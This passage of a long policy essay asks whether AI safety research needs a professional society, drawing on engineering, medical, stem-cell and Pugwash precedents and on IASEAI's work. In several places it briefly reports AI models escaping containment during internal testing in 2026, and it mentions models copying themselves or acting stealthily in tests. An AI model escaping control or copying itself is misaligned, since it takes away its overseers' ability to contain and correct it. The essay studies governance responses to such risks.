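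The main criticism of the American Society of Civil Engineers' (ASCE) infrastructure report card is that civil engineers profit from the spending it recommends. In Strong Towns' *The ASCE Infrastructure Report Card Is Propaganda. We Deserve Better* (2025), the engineer Charles Marohn asks why the funding gap keeps growing after the largest infrastructure investment in American history. Higher construction prices and ASCE's addition of broadband to the report card in 2025 may explain part of the growth. But Marohn's point about motive is hard to dismiss, because Maria Lehman, a past ASCE president, described the report card's effect on the profession and the construction industry as more funding and steadier projects.

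Independent research also casts doubt on the case for more spending. Duranton, Nagpal and Turner find in *Transportation Infrastructure in the US* that most American transport infrastructure is not deteriorating. They see high returns in examining how the money is divided, but not in a massive increase. Their work covers only transport, so the engineers could still be right about water pipes and dams.

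### The American Medical Association

The American Medical Association (AMA) has often lobbied for policies that protected doctors' incomes while arguing that they were best for patients. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld the AMA's conviction for conspiring against a prepaid health plan in Washington, D.C., that employed doctors on salaries. In 1949 the AMA spent about $1.5 million, then a record for American lobbying, to fight President Truman's plan for national health insurance. It also opposed Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people that Congress created in 1965.

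In 1997 the AMA and five other medical organisations warned that the United States would soon have too many doctors and asked the government to pay for fewer training places. Later that year Congress capped the number of places that Medicare would fund. The AMA now warns of a shortage and lobbies for more places. It may have been sincere both times, since many experts in the 1990s predicted a surplus. But having fewer doctors also means less competition for existing ones, and legislators could not have told from the AMA's advice which motive mattered more.

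An AI safety society would invite the same suspicion if it asked for bigger grants and wanted to restrict them to its own certified members.

### Who pays for AI safety research

Philanthropists pay for most AI safety research outside AI companies. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates what the main funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
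|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | $45 million |
| Six smaller funders | about $32 million | about $93 million |

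The 2026 column adds up to about $1.85 billion, but the true total is somewhat lower because some funders pass money to others on the list. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is uncertain because the foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by November.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, provides more than half of the total. By the narrower count in its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. That would be about a sixfold rise in two years, much faster than the NIH's. Most of the money comes from one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, so if they changed their minds, many new safety organisations could end up in the same position as young biologists in 2004.

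Philanthropy may increase research funding before lobbying does. Smith cites an estimate that share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, though only some of this would go to AI safety.

Governments spend much less. Mint's *AI oversight* puts the annual budget of the UK's AI Security Institute at about £66 million and that of its American counterpart at $10 million. The British institute also leads the Alignment Project, a £27 million research fund to which OpenAI contributed £5.6 million (the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the American centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. In June a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding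 (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)).

Several groups already lobby for government money. In 2024 some 60 companies, universities and advocacy groups, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asked Congress to make the American centre permanent. The Computing Research Association, which represents university departments and laboratories, lobbies for computing research in general, so its success may not increase the share that goes to safety. In 2024 a group of scientists asked for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety, but they had no organisation like the civil engineers' to repeat the request every year.

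Public funding would make AI safety research less dependent on a few donors and on the share prices of AI companies. A society could also lobby for things that philanthropists find hard to supply, such as permanent university posts and a government testing centre with enough staff. The case for lobbying just to increase total funding is weaker. Coefficient Giving thinks it is limited mainly by a shortage of its own staff, not of money, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. If so, extra grants would mostly raise salaries, at least for a while.

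### Can a lobbyist be trusted to state the risk?

Economists could test the civil engineers' claims against data on roads and bridges. There is no comparable data on AI catastrophes because none has happened. Legislators therefore have to rely heavily on professional researchers, who stand to receive more money if their estimates of the danger are high. Members who own shares in AI companies have the opposite interest, because an alarming estimate could delay a product. A society with both kinds of member can't assume the two biases will cancel out.

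A claim can be true even when the people making it have a financial interest in it. The anaesthetists campaigned against accidents that were raising their insurance premiums, and the accidents were real. Their foundation also paid for research itself, so it didn't have to exaggerate the danger to a legislature to get the work done.

Some funders of AI safety have adopted rules against conflicts of interest. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving by default donates its stakes in for-profit AI companies to a malaria charity, so that it gains nothing from the policies it supports. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. A society could adopt similar rules, but it would also have to examine its other donors. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, for example, received $1.95 million in 2025 from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against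 building superintelligence.

A society could also separate its risk estimates from its funding requests. People who will not apply for the grants could write the estimates and publish them before the society decides what to request. An independent agency could then award the money in an open competition, with no preference for members. The society could name topics that need less funding, which would cost some members money and make its other advice more credible.

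Outsiders could check the society's honesty by comparing its forecasts with reported incidents. If it predicted 20 serious containment failures a year and companies kept reporting five, legislators could discount its next warning. This works for common incidents, but accurate forecasts of those would be weak evidence that the society's estimate of the probability of a catastrophe is right. Legislators could reasonably trust the society on which research problems remain unsolved and which laboratories lack computing power, but on the probability of a catastrophe they should also consult a panel whose members' budgets don't depend on the answer.

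## International reach without legal power

Lobbying persuades one government at a time. An international society would also want people to follow its rules in countries where it has few members and no influence over legislators. It can't compel them, but journals, funders, ethics boards and governments can adopt its rules and refuse publication, funding or approval to people who break them.

### How a guideline gains force

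| Who applies the guideline | What it costs to ignore it | What this needs | Does it reach unpublished company research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journals and conferences | They refuse the paper | Researchers who want to publish, and editors who check | No |
| Funders | The researcher loses the grant | Researchers who depend on outside money | Only if the company takes the grant |
| Ethics boards | The project can't start | A board with authority over the project, and honest applications | Only where the law or the company requires a board |
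| Governments | Fines, prison or a ban on the product | A law that copies the guideline, and an agency that enforces it | Yes, within the country's jurisdiction |

Journals can act quickly. In September 2004 a group of leading medical journals announced that they would refuse to publish clinical trials that were not in a public register, with a final deadline a year later. Between May and October 2005 the number of trials in the main American register rose from 13,153 to 22,714, an increase that little else could explain.

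The threat worked on drug companies because doctors trust published trials. An AI company can announce a model in a blog post and then sell it, and it pays for its own research. No journal or outside funder had power over the internal tests from which models escaped in 2026. Ethics boards mostly review research on people and animals, so they would seldom see such a test. The remaining route is national law, through which the radiological protection commission's dose limits came to apply to European employers.

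### The stem-cell society

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, and scientists usually obtain them from embryos a few days old. According to *100 plus years of stem cell research*, Leonard Zon founded the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) when several countries were debating how to regulate research on these cells and the researchers had no international forum. About 500 people attended its first annual meetings, which began in 2003, and recent meetings have drawn 3,000 to 4,000. ISSCR now has nearly 5,000 members in more than 80 countries.

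| Year | Change to the society's guidelines | Growing human embryos past 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | First guidelines, on embryonic stem-cell research | Prohibited |
| 2008 | Separate guidelines on developing treatments | Not covered |
| 2016 | A single document that also covers other embryo research | Prohibited |
| 2021 | Five categories of review instead of three | Possible after special review, if the law and the public allow it |
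| 2025 | Stricter rules for embryo models made from stem cells | No change |

Governments had already adopted the 14-day limit before the society did. Around the fourteenth day an embryo develops the primitive streak, the first sign of the body's main axis, and after that it can no longer split into twins. A British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the limit in 1984, and Parliament made it law in 1990. China put it into national guidelines in 2003.

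For decades the limit did not constrain research, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in a laboratory for that long. In 2016 one team in Britain and another in the United States came close to the limit, and both ended their experiments to comply with it. No federal law required the American team to stop, so its decision is some evidence that guidelines alone can restrain researchers.

The limit was now hindering research, and some scientists wanted to extend it to 28 days. *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* sets out the dispute. The third and fourth weeks of development are a "black box" where scientists might find causes of miscarriage and developmental defects. A 2021 British study of rare embryos from 16 to 19 days after fertilisation also found that the nervous system had not begun to form. Defenders of the limit replied that its authority came from political agreement,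 and that scientists should not abandon it before society had agreed on a replacement.

The society's 2021 guidelines removed the ban. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* reports that the society asked national academies, funders and regulators to organise public discussion of a longer limit. Where the public broadly supported a longer limit and the law allowed it, a special scientific and ethical review could then approve individual projects.

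This did not change the law anywhere. *Survey of Japanese researchers and the public* describes several sets of Japanese government rules that still contain the 14-day limit, and British researchers could not go past 14 days without an act of Parliament. The change mattered most in places such as parts of the United States, where an ethics board following the society's guidelines might be the only obstacle. It also removed a restriction on the society's own members, which gave outsiders reason to ask for public discussion beforehand rather than afterward.

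The revision also split the old "prohibited" category into "currently not permitted" and "prohibited", according to *Human embryo research, stem cell-derived embryo models and in vitro gametogenesis*. The society moved heritable gene editing, which makes changes to an embryo's genes that its descendants can inherit, into the first category. Some critics thought this was a step towards allowing it.

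The society tightened its rules in the latest revision, version 1.2 of August 2025, which deals only with embryo models, according to ISSCR (2025). These are structures grown from stem cells that imitate an early embryo. Every project with a three-dimensional model now needs appropriate review, a clear scientific purpose and a defined end point. BioNews' *ISSCR requires expanded oversight of embryo models, bans ectogenesis* reports that the society also banned using the models for ectogenesis, meaning development outside the womb.

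### The gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. The society's 2016 guidelines prohibited this, but none of the four routes stopped him.

He Jiankui raised his own money for the embryo-editing experiment, so no public funder reviewed it. Chinese investigators found that he had used a forged ethics approval. Journals declined to publish the experiment, but the girls had already been born. Chinese rules from 2003 banned fertility clinics from altering embryos' genes, but carried no criminal penalty that matched the offence. A court eventually sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally, and China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime in 2021.

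Several American scientists had known of his plans, and some had advised him against them, but none made them public, and they had no obvious body to tell. A World Health Organization committee later recommended a channel for reporting such work. An AI society could set one up when it is founded, since its members are likely to hear of dangerous experiments before any government does.

The guidelines may still have discouraged others. Nobody announced another such birth in the following years, though He Jiankui's prison sentence could explain that equally well.

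### Clinics selling unproven treatments

The society's 2008 guidelines condemned selling stem-cell treatments to patients before trials had shown that they were safe and effective, but the trade grew. Leigh Turner, a bioethicist, and Paul Knoepfler, a stem-cell biologist, searched the web for American businesses advertising such treatments, and Turner repeated the search five years later.

| Year of publication | Businesses | Clinics |
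|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 351 | 570 |
| 2021 | 1,480 | 2,754 |

Better searching may explain some of the nearly fivefold increase in clinics, but probably not all of it. Three women went blind or lost most of their sight after a Florida clinic injected cells from their own fat into their eyes in 2015.

These clinics are funded by patients' fees and don't need journals or grants. In 2010 the society invited patients to submit the names of clinics so it could check them for ethical and regulatory oversight, but it suspended the service, reportedly after threats of legal action. An AI society that planned to name unsafe companies would need legal insurance first.

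The society had the most influence over academic researchers, who depend on one another for publication, grants and reputation. Frontier AI companies are more like the clinics in that customers and investors can support them whatever other scientists think. But they care more than the clinics do about their reputation among researchers, whom they need to recruit.

### The Declaration of Helsinki

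The World Medical Association is a federation of national medical associations. In 1964 it adopted the Declaration of Helsinki, a statement of ethical principles for research on people. The declaration had little force at first. American government researchers went on withholding treatment from Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, until 1972, and medical journals published their results.

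To enforce the declaration, the 1975 revision called for an independent committee to review each research plan and for journals to reject reports of experiments that broke the declaration. Governments then made such committees compulsory for much medical research. In 1996, drug regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States agreed on detailed rules for trials, based partly on the declaration.

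The declaration reached companies through drug regulators. A company can choose not to publish a trial in a journal, but it has to show the data to a regulator before it can sell the drug, and the regulator can inspect the hospitals where the trial took place. An AI society's testing standard would gain similar force if a government required companies to provide evidence that they had followed it before releasing a model.

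Governments don't have to follow later versions of the Declaration of Helsinki. The World Medical Association restricted the use of placebos in 2000, and the US Food and Drug Administration disagreed. In 2008 the agency stopped requiring foreign trials to follow the declaration and referred to separate rules on good clinical practice instead.

Compliance is much better for some duties than others. Since 2000 the declaration has asked researchers to make negative as well as positive results public. A 2018 study found that researchers had reported results on the European register for only half of the 7,274 trials whose results were due. Companies had reported results for 68 percent of their trials, and universities and other non-commercial sponsors for 11 percent. Companies may have done better because they have staff for the paperwork and strong reasons to stay on good terms with regulators.

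Editors also accept paperwork that shows little about what happened. A 2019 review of 445 papers on organ transplants in China found that 73 percent reported approval from an ethics committee, but 99 percent did not report that the organ donors had consented. The journals were mostly English-language ones that required ethical approval. If an AI conference asked authors only to confirm that they had followed a safety standard, their answers would probably also show little about what they had done.

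### Pugwash

The stem-cell society and the World Medical Association wrote rules for their own fields, whereas the Pugwash conferences tried to influence governments by keeping scientists from rival states in contact. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met for the first conference in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons. They came as individuals and spoke in private, although the Soviet scientists needed their government's permission to attend.

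Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes the Pugwash conferences as influential in achieving the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. Participants have made similar claims. Pugwash and one of its founders, Joseph Rotblat, shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

Historians can document that ideas passed through the meetings to governments. It is much harder to show that the treaties depended on them.

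During the nuclear test ban negotiations, for example, American and Soviet scientists at a 1962 Pugwash conference proposed sealed, automatic earthquake detectors that could reveal secret underground tests. That December, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered to accept three of them on Soviet territory. But the two governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow, and the 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests or include the detectors.

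The conferences more plausibly influenced the 1972 treaty on missile defence. From 1964, American scientists argued at Pugwash that defences would lead the other side to build more missiles. Soviet participants at first found this absurd, and in 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still defended such systems to President Johnson. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista used interviews and Soviet documents to argue that the scientists' contacts helped change minds in Moscow. But the Soviet government also had other reasons to negotiate, since missile defence was expensive and unreliable and the United States had begun to build its own system.

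The contact was also fragile. Chinese scientists stopped attending after 1960 and did not return until 1985, so they were absent while China developed and tested its first nuclear weapons.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The closest equivalent in AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of invitation-only meetings. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University convened the first in October 2023 at Ditchley Park in England, as CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) reports. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists four later meetings, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, Shanghai in 2025 and London in 2026.

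Each meeting has ended with a public statement. The London statement, reproduced in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), forecasts that by about April 2027 people with very few resources will have some of the cyberattack abilities that only states used to have. Its recommendations suggest that Chinese and Western scientists can agree on quite specific measures. It recommends that governments and developers agree on capability levels that trigger testing and delay a model's release, "codified through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". It also asks governments to require DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders.

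It is unclear whether the dialogues have led governments to act. In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Five months earlier, the London scientists had called on the United States and China to coordinate, but the escape of OpenAI's models had since given both governments a more obvious reason to do so. Tsinghua CISS, a centre for security studies, argues that experts at IDAIS and similar meetings have already discussed many of the technical questions and that the main obstacles are now political. If so, another meeting of scientists would add little until the politics changed, though governments could then use what the scientists had already agreed.

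The dialogues show that contact is possible among a few dozen eminent people. A society would need thousands of ordinary researchers to join, who have less protection if their government or employer objects.

### Could Chinese and American researchers share one society?

A dispute in March 2026 showed how easily an international body can lose its Chinese members. On 23 March the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, which is run by a foundation in California, linked to a broad US sanctions database in its handbook and barred papers from the institutions listed. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) names Huawei and SenseTime among the companies affected. On 25 March the China Computer Federation asked Chinese researchers not to submit papers to the conference or review for it.

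The organisers apologised on 27 March. They blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers and replaced the link with a much narrower list, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026). But the China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest federation of scientists, still refused to count papers at the 2026 conference as academic achievements. One Chinese scientist quoted in The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) said many colleagues would not submit because they feared for their careers.

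China had contributed more of the conference's papers than the United States the year before, so a society without Chinese members would miss a large part of the field. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications and found that joint work on AI between the two countries peaked in 2019.

American law doesn't forbid a shared society, but it limits what members could do together. Caixin Global notes that since 2004 journals have been free to review and copy-edit papers by authors under sanctions, but that substantially rewriting or co-authoring a paper could count as a prohibited service. Drafting a safety standard looks more like co-authoring than reviewing. The society would need legal advice, and perhaps a licence, before it put an employee of a sanctioned company on a drafting committee.

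Export controls add a second problem. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic had to disable both models for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The department lifted the order at the end of the month. While such an order is in force, an American member who let a Chinese colleague test a restricted model could break the law even if both were in the same room in California.

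China restricts its researchers too. People doing advanced AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to travel abroad if the government considers them strategically important, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, adds that it is unclear which roles or seniority levels the rule covers. Members could meet online without travel approval, but they would still have to be careful about what they said.

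Employers on both sides would object to much of the rest. A researcher at OpenAI can't tell a researcher at DeepSeek how a safety test works if the method would also help a competitor. The members who could speak freely would mostly be academics, who have seldom had internal access to the newest models.

| Activity | Could Chinese and American members do it together in 2026? |
|---|---|
| Publish research and hold open meetings | Yes, though visas, travel approval and boycotts would reduce attendance |
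| Agree on terms and basic precautions | Yes, from public information, with legal checks on who drafts the text |
| Compare incidents that companies have already disclosed | Yes |
| Test an unreleased model together | Rarely, and only with the company's and often the government's consent |
| Inspect each other's companies | Not without an agreement between companies or governments |

The nuclear operators' world association can inspect plants across borders only because the plants' owners are its members.

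A society based in a third country could bring Chinese and American experts together, as Singapore has done. The steering committee for the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) included Yao and Xue Lan from China and Russell and Dawn Song from the United States. Registering the society in Singapore would also put its own decisions outside direct American jurisdiction, though its American members would still have to obey American law.

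A federation of national societies might survive a political dispute better than a single society. The Chinese federation that boycotted NeurIPS also hosted a meeting with the International Science Council in Beijing for more than 1,000 delegates, according to the Australian Academy of Science's *Australia represented at international science gathering in China*. But the federation works under the Communist Party's leadership, so it could hardly pass the test of acting against its own government. Individual membership, with a branch in each country, would give independent researchers more of a voice, but Chinese authorities could close the branch.

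The most useful joint project may be the modest one of defining an AI "incident". The Chinese and American governments have agreed to talk about AI incidents, but the investor Stephen Wu asked whether their text defines the term and who would be at each end of the line (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). The two presidents promised more cooperation on AI when they met again on 19 November but announced no major breakthrough. Researchers from both countries could write the definition using the model escapes that companies have already made public. They would have to decide, for example, whether a model that reaches a foreign server but changes nothing there should trigger a call, and how the country whose model escaped could show that it had not ordered an attack.

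## What existing AI and computing societies do now

A society that already had Chinese and American members could host that work. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) has two professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, on its steering committee. Older computing societies have far more members and money, but AI safety is a small part of what they do.

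### How IASEAI works

IASEAI grew out of disappointment with governments. Their momentum towards cooperation stalled after they held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, according to CDAC Network, a humanitarian organisation that later became an IASEAI affiliate. Stuart Russell began chairing a steering committee in May 2024, and the founders incorporated the association as a nonprofit that November. IASEAI has more than 2,000 members, according to CDAC Network.

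Surf Wiki's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI* lists Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark, Kate Crawford, Alondra Nelson, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Francesca Rossi of IBM among the members of the association's steering committee. Bengio and Tegmark warn of losing control of AI, while Crawford and Nelson are better known for their work on the harm it does now.

A council develops IASEAI's policies, and council members sit on its committees. The community committee includes Margaret Mitchell and Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face. It also includes Helen McElhinney, who chairs a working group on people's right to know when AI shapes decisions about them. McElhinney directs CDAC Network, a humanitarian network, rather than building AI, and was appointed to the council. IASEAI meets and publishes like a professional society, but for now it looks closer to an advocacy group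 with many expert members. Any new body has to appoint its first leaders, so who chooses the next council will be a better test of whether IASEAI is becoming a professional society.

In February 2025 the Future of Life Institute announced a $1.85 million grant to IASEAI for general support (*International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, 2025). It announced another, of $1.95 million, in July 2026. Tegmark, who helps to steer IASEAI, is president of the institute, which is IASEAI's largest known funder.

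Membership dues could not easily replace that money. The two grants were announced about 17 months apart. If the second has to last as long as the first, it provides roughly $1.4 million a year. To replace it, 2,000 members would each have to pay about $700 a year, whereas professional members of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) have long paid about $100.

Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026) summarises a webinar that IASEAI held in January 2026. The association had 136 affiliated organisations, refused corporate gifts and was seeking a formal link with the standards organisation ISO. The summary describes it as run entirely by volunteers, although the 2025 headcount of safety organisations listed three staff. Refusing corporate gifts protects it from one kind of pressure, but technology companies still pay the salaries of some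 of its committee members.

IASEAI's council had cut about 50 proposals down to a short list of goals for the year. The most demanding was a rule that would bar members from working on certain autonomous weapons, much as the American Medical Association forbids doctors to take part in executions. It would be the first IASEAI rule to make some members lose work. The medical precedent is mixed, because North Carolina's highest court ruled in 2009 that the state's medical board could not punish doctors for attending executions that state law required them to attend.

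### Two conferences and a call to action

IASEAI held its first conference on 6 and 7 February 2025 at the OECD's headquarters in Paris, days before governments met in the city for the AI Action Summit. The conference ended with a ten-point call to action. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI*, the points included more publicly funded research and steps to stop AI from disrupting institutions and society. Surf Wiki also lists global cooperation and binding safety standards.

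The governments' final statement instead gave priority to "making innovation in AI thrive", which Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris* describes with approval. The United States and Britain declined to sign even this statement. The Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025) reports that the conference mostly drew people who already cared about AI safety. Forrester's *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference* calls the absence of businesses that buy AI unfortunate, since they could demand safer products from their suppliers.

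The second IASEAI conference took place at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris from 24 to 26 February 2026. More than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* (2026). Russell told them that AI systems' behaviour in tests was giving off "flashing warning signals", as The Star's *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher says* (2026) reports. The IASEAI proceedings came out in July, with 58 items on subjects including the environmental record of AI companies and whether models can act stealthily.

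*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, is one of the boldest IASEAI papers. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, a limit that many existing models already exceed. Nobody could keep more computing power outside monitored facilities than the equivalent of 16 high-end chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Publishing the paper does not commit IASEAI to the ban.

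### Safety before release

In September 2026, NDTV asked Russell about Dario Amodei's proposal to slow frontier AI development. Russell compared this to driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wants a barrier that a company can pass only by demonstrating that its system has the necessary safety properties, as aircraft makers must before their planes carry passengers. He thought Amodei's essay was really a call for this too.

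NDTV introduced him as a Berkeley professor rather than as IASEAI's president, but the association's goals for 2026 are similar. They include a list of forbidden behaviours, such as a model copying itself or giving advice on biological weapons, and a requirement that companies prove their models comply before releasing them.

At the webinar Russell suggested different limits for different harms. It might be acceptable for a model to impersonate a human once a month, but the risk of human extinction should be limited to perhaps 1 in 100 million a year. That is 100,000 times stricter than the radiological commission's ceiling for a worker's risk of death, which seems reasonable when everyone is exposed. With about 8 billion people alive, a risk at that limit still means 80 expected deaths a year.

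No developer could meet that limit today. Testing can't show that the risk is that small, and Russell's plan depends on mathematical guarantees that nobody knows how to give for a large language model. The rule would therefore stop the release of the most capable models until someone learned how to understand them or build them differently. Russell accepts that today's training method may prove unusable. Supporters should be clear about this, because a legislator who votes for a safety test may not realise that none of today's most capable models would pass it.

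A barrier at release would also come too late to prevent accidents during internal testing, such as the escapes of 2026. Russell told NDTV that countries also need guarantees that nobody can build, let alone deploy, an uncontrollable system. Such guarantees would require control over research as well as products.

### The older societies

In 2009 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Eric Horvitz, had a panel of researchers consider AI's long-term future. Most doubted that machines would suddenly become far more intelligent than people, but they agreed that more research into verifying how complex systems behave would be valuable. Horvitz and Bart Selman, who co-chaired the panel, are now on IASEAI's steering committee.

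AAAI and ACM have jointly run a conference on AI, ethics and society since 2018. AAAI's *AIES 2025 Program* (2025) covers the eighth conference, in Madrid. The proceedings of AAAI's main conference also include a special track on alignment, meaning research on making AI systems do what people intend (AAAI, 2026).

ACM's code of ethics, revised in 2018, includes a passage that anticipates Russell's position. Under it, members should take extraordinary care over the risks of machine-learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, they should keep reassessing those risks as people use it, or not deploy it. This rule would cover every frontier model, but the experiment with software engineers gives little reason to think many members follow it. ACM's policy council added principles for generative AI in 2023, and its US policy committee issued further recommendations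 in 2025, according to AIhub's *Top AI ethics and policy issues of 2025* (2026).

IEEE has done the most on standards. It published a long guide to ethical design in 2019 and has since issued a series of standards, beginning with IEEE 7000, a procedure for identifying ethical concerns while designing a system. A 2024 standard in the series covers how autonomous systems should fail safely. Like the international standards on AI risk, the IEEE standards mostly let each organisation set its own limit on risk.

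The societies' conference rules cover how researchers treat people and report results. For example, ACM requires authors to protect human participants, and AAAI has invited authors to add an ethics statement to their papers. Neither rule applies to research that companies don't publish.

All three societies can discipline members, but none is publicly known to have suspended or expelled anyone for unsafe AI work. These proceedings are usually confidential, so there may have been cases unknown to outsiders, though secret cases would do little to deter anyone else.

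The table shows which of the four functions each of the four bodies performs. "Done" means the body performs the function, whether or not doing so has any effect, and "not done" means there is no known public example of the body performing it.

| Function | IASEAI | AAAI | ACM | IEEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring safety effort | Not done: its conference publishes studies of the field, but it keeps no regular count | Not done: it has surveyed researchers' opinions, not safety staff or spending | Not done | Not done |
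| Standards for risk analysis | Partly done: it has goals for forbidden behaviours but no finished standard | Not done | Partly done: its code requires attention to risk but gives no method or limit | Partly done: it has published procedures and a fail-safe standard, without a limit on risk |
| Culture of responsibility | Partly done: it holds conferences and is considering a rule on weapons | Partly done: it has a code, an ethics conference and an alignment track | Done: it has a code, teaching cases, ethics conferences and a disciplinary procedure | Partly done: it has a code and a disciplinary procedure, but stopped advising individuals |
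| Lobbying for research funding | Partly done: its 2025 call asked for more public research | Partly done: it helped write a 2019 plan for American AI research in general | Not done for safety research specifically | Partly done: its American arm lobbies for research in general |

None of the four societies tracks how much effort goes into AI safety, although any of them could start doing so with public data. The entries on lobbying overstate what the societies have done for safety, because AAAI and IEEE have lobbied for research in general rather than for safety.

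### A new society or an old one?

IASEAI is far smaller than ACM, which has about 100,000 members, and IEEE, which has more than 400,000. The older bodies also have paid staff, journals and disciplinary committees, and IEEE has a standards-writing procedure that companies already know. IASEAI relies on the press of AAAI, another older society, to handle its conference papers.

An established society could extend its work to AI safety at fairly low cost. ACM has dozens of special interest groups, each with its own members, officers and conferences, and one of them has covered AI since 1966. A group for AI safety would start with ACM's code of ethics and disciplinary procedure. But it would probably need ACM's approval before taking a public position, and many ACM members work for the companies it might want to criticise.

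The main argument for a new body is that existing societies have other priorities. AAAI exists to advance AI, and its members' careers depend on that. About 70 percent of the 475 people surveyed for its 2025 report on the future of the field opposed halting research on human-level AI until there was a way to control it fully. Some of them might support Russell's barrier, which is a condition for release rather than research. But AAAI would struggle to campaign for anything that stopped its members' work, and *An International Agreement* would restrict research by many of the people who read its journals.

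The older societies have also retreated from ethics work when it became awkward. ACM withdrew from work on licensing software engineers, though it had some good reasons, and IEEE closed its ethics hotline within about a year. BCS, also an established society, has been bolder and wants a public register of people in high-stakes AI roles, but it mainly represents one country.

IEEE began work on its 7000 standard in 2016 and published it in 2021. If a rule for containing AI models also took five years to write, the models it covered would probably no longer be in use.

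An old society may also be no safer from political disputes. In May 2019 IEEE barred employees of the Chinese company Huawei from reviewing papers because of American sanctions, then lifted the ban within a week. IASEAI has its headquarters in Paris, but its American members would be subject to the same sanctions law.

Dividing the work may be best. IASEAI could draft a containment rule in a few months and revise it every year, and IEEE could turn the parts that prove stable into a formal standard. ACM could then discipline members who broke it. This would keep IASEAI from duplicating existing institutions, but it depends on the older societies being willing to enforce rules they did not write.

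### Present harms and loss of control

IASEAI's name includes both safety and ethics, but researchers in the two fields mostly work separately. Roytburg (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that 83 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. If the two fields were the same size and researchers chose their co-authors at random, the figure would be about 50 percent.

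*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and harms that had already occurred, while the safety papers dealt more with risks from future capabilities. Concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance appeared in both.

All the ethics papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected came from two conferences that ACM runs or helps to run. They had to gather most of the safety papers from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers, because no peer-reviewed conference was devoted to safety alone. The older societies had provided dedicated conferences for ethics but not for safety, which is a reason for a new body, though IASEAI's conference serves both fields.

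Some of the disagreement is bitter. The article in Tech Policy Press calls the risks that dominated earlier summits "far-fetched" and welcomes their neglect at the Paris summit. Many ethics researchers fear that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from people AI is harming now, and some safety researchers consider bias in a hiring tool minor compared with human extinction.

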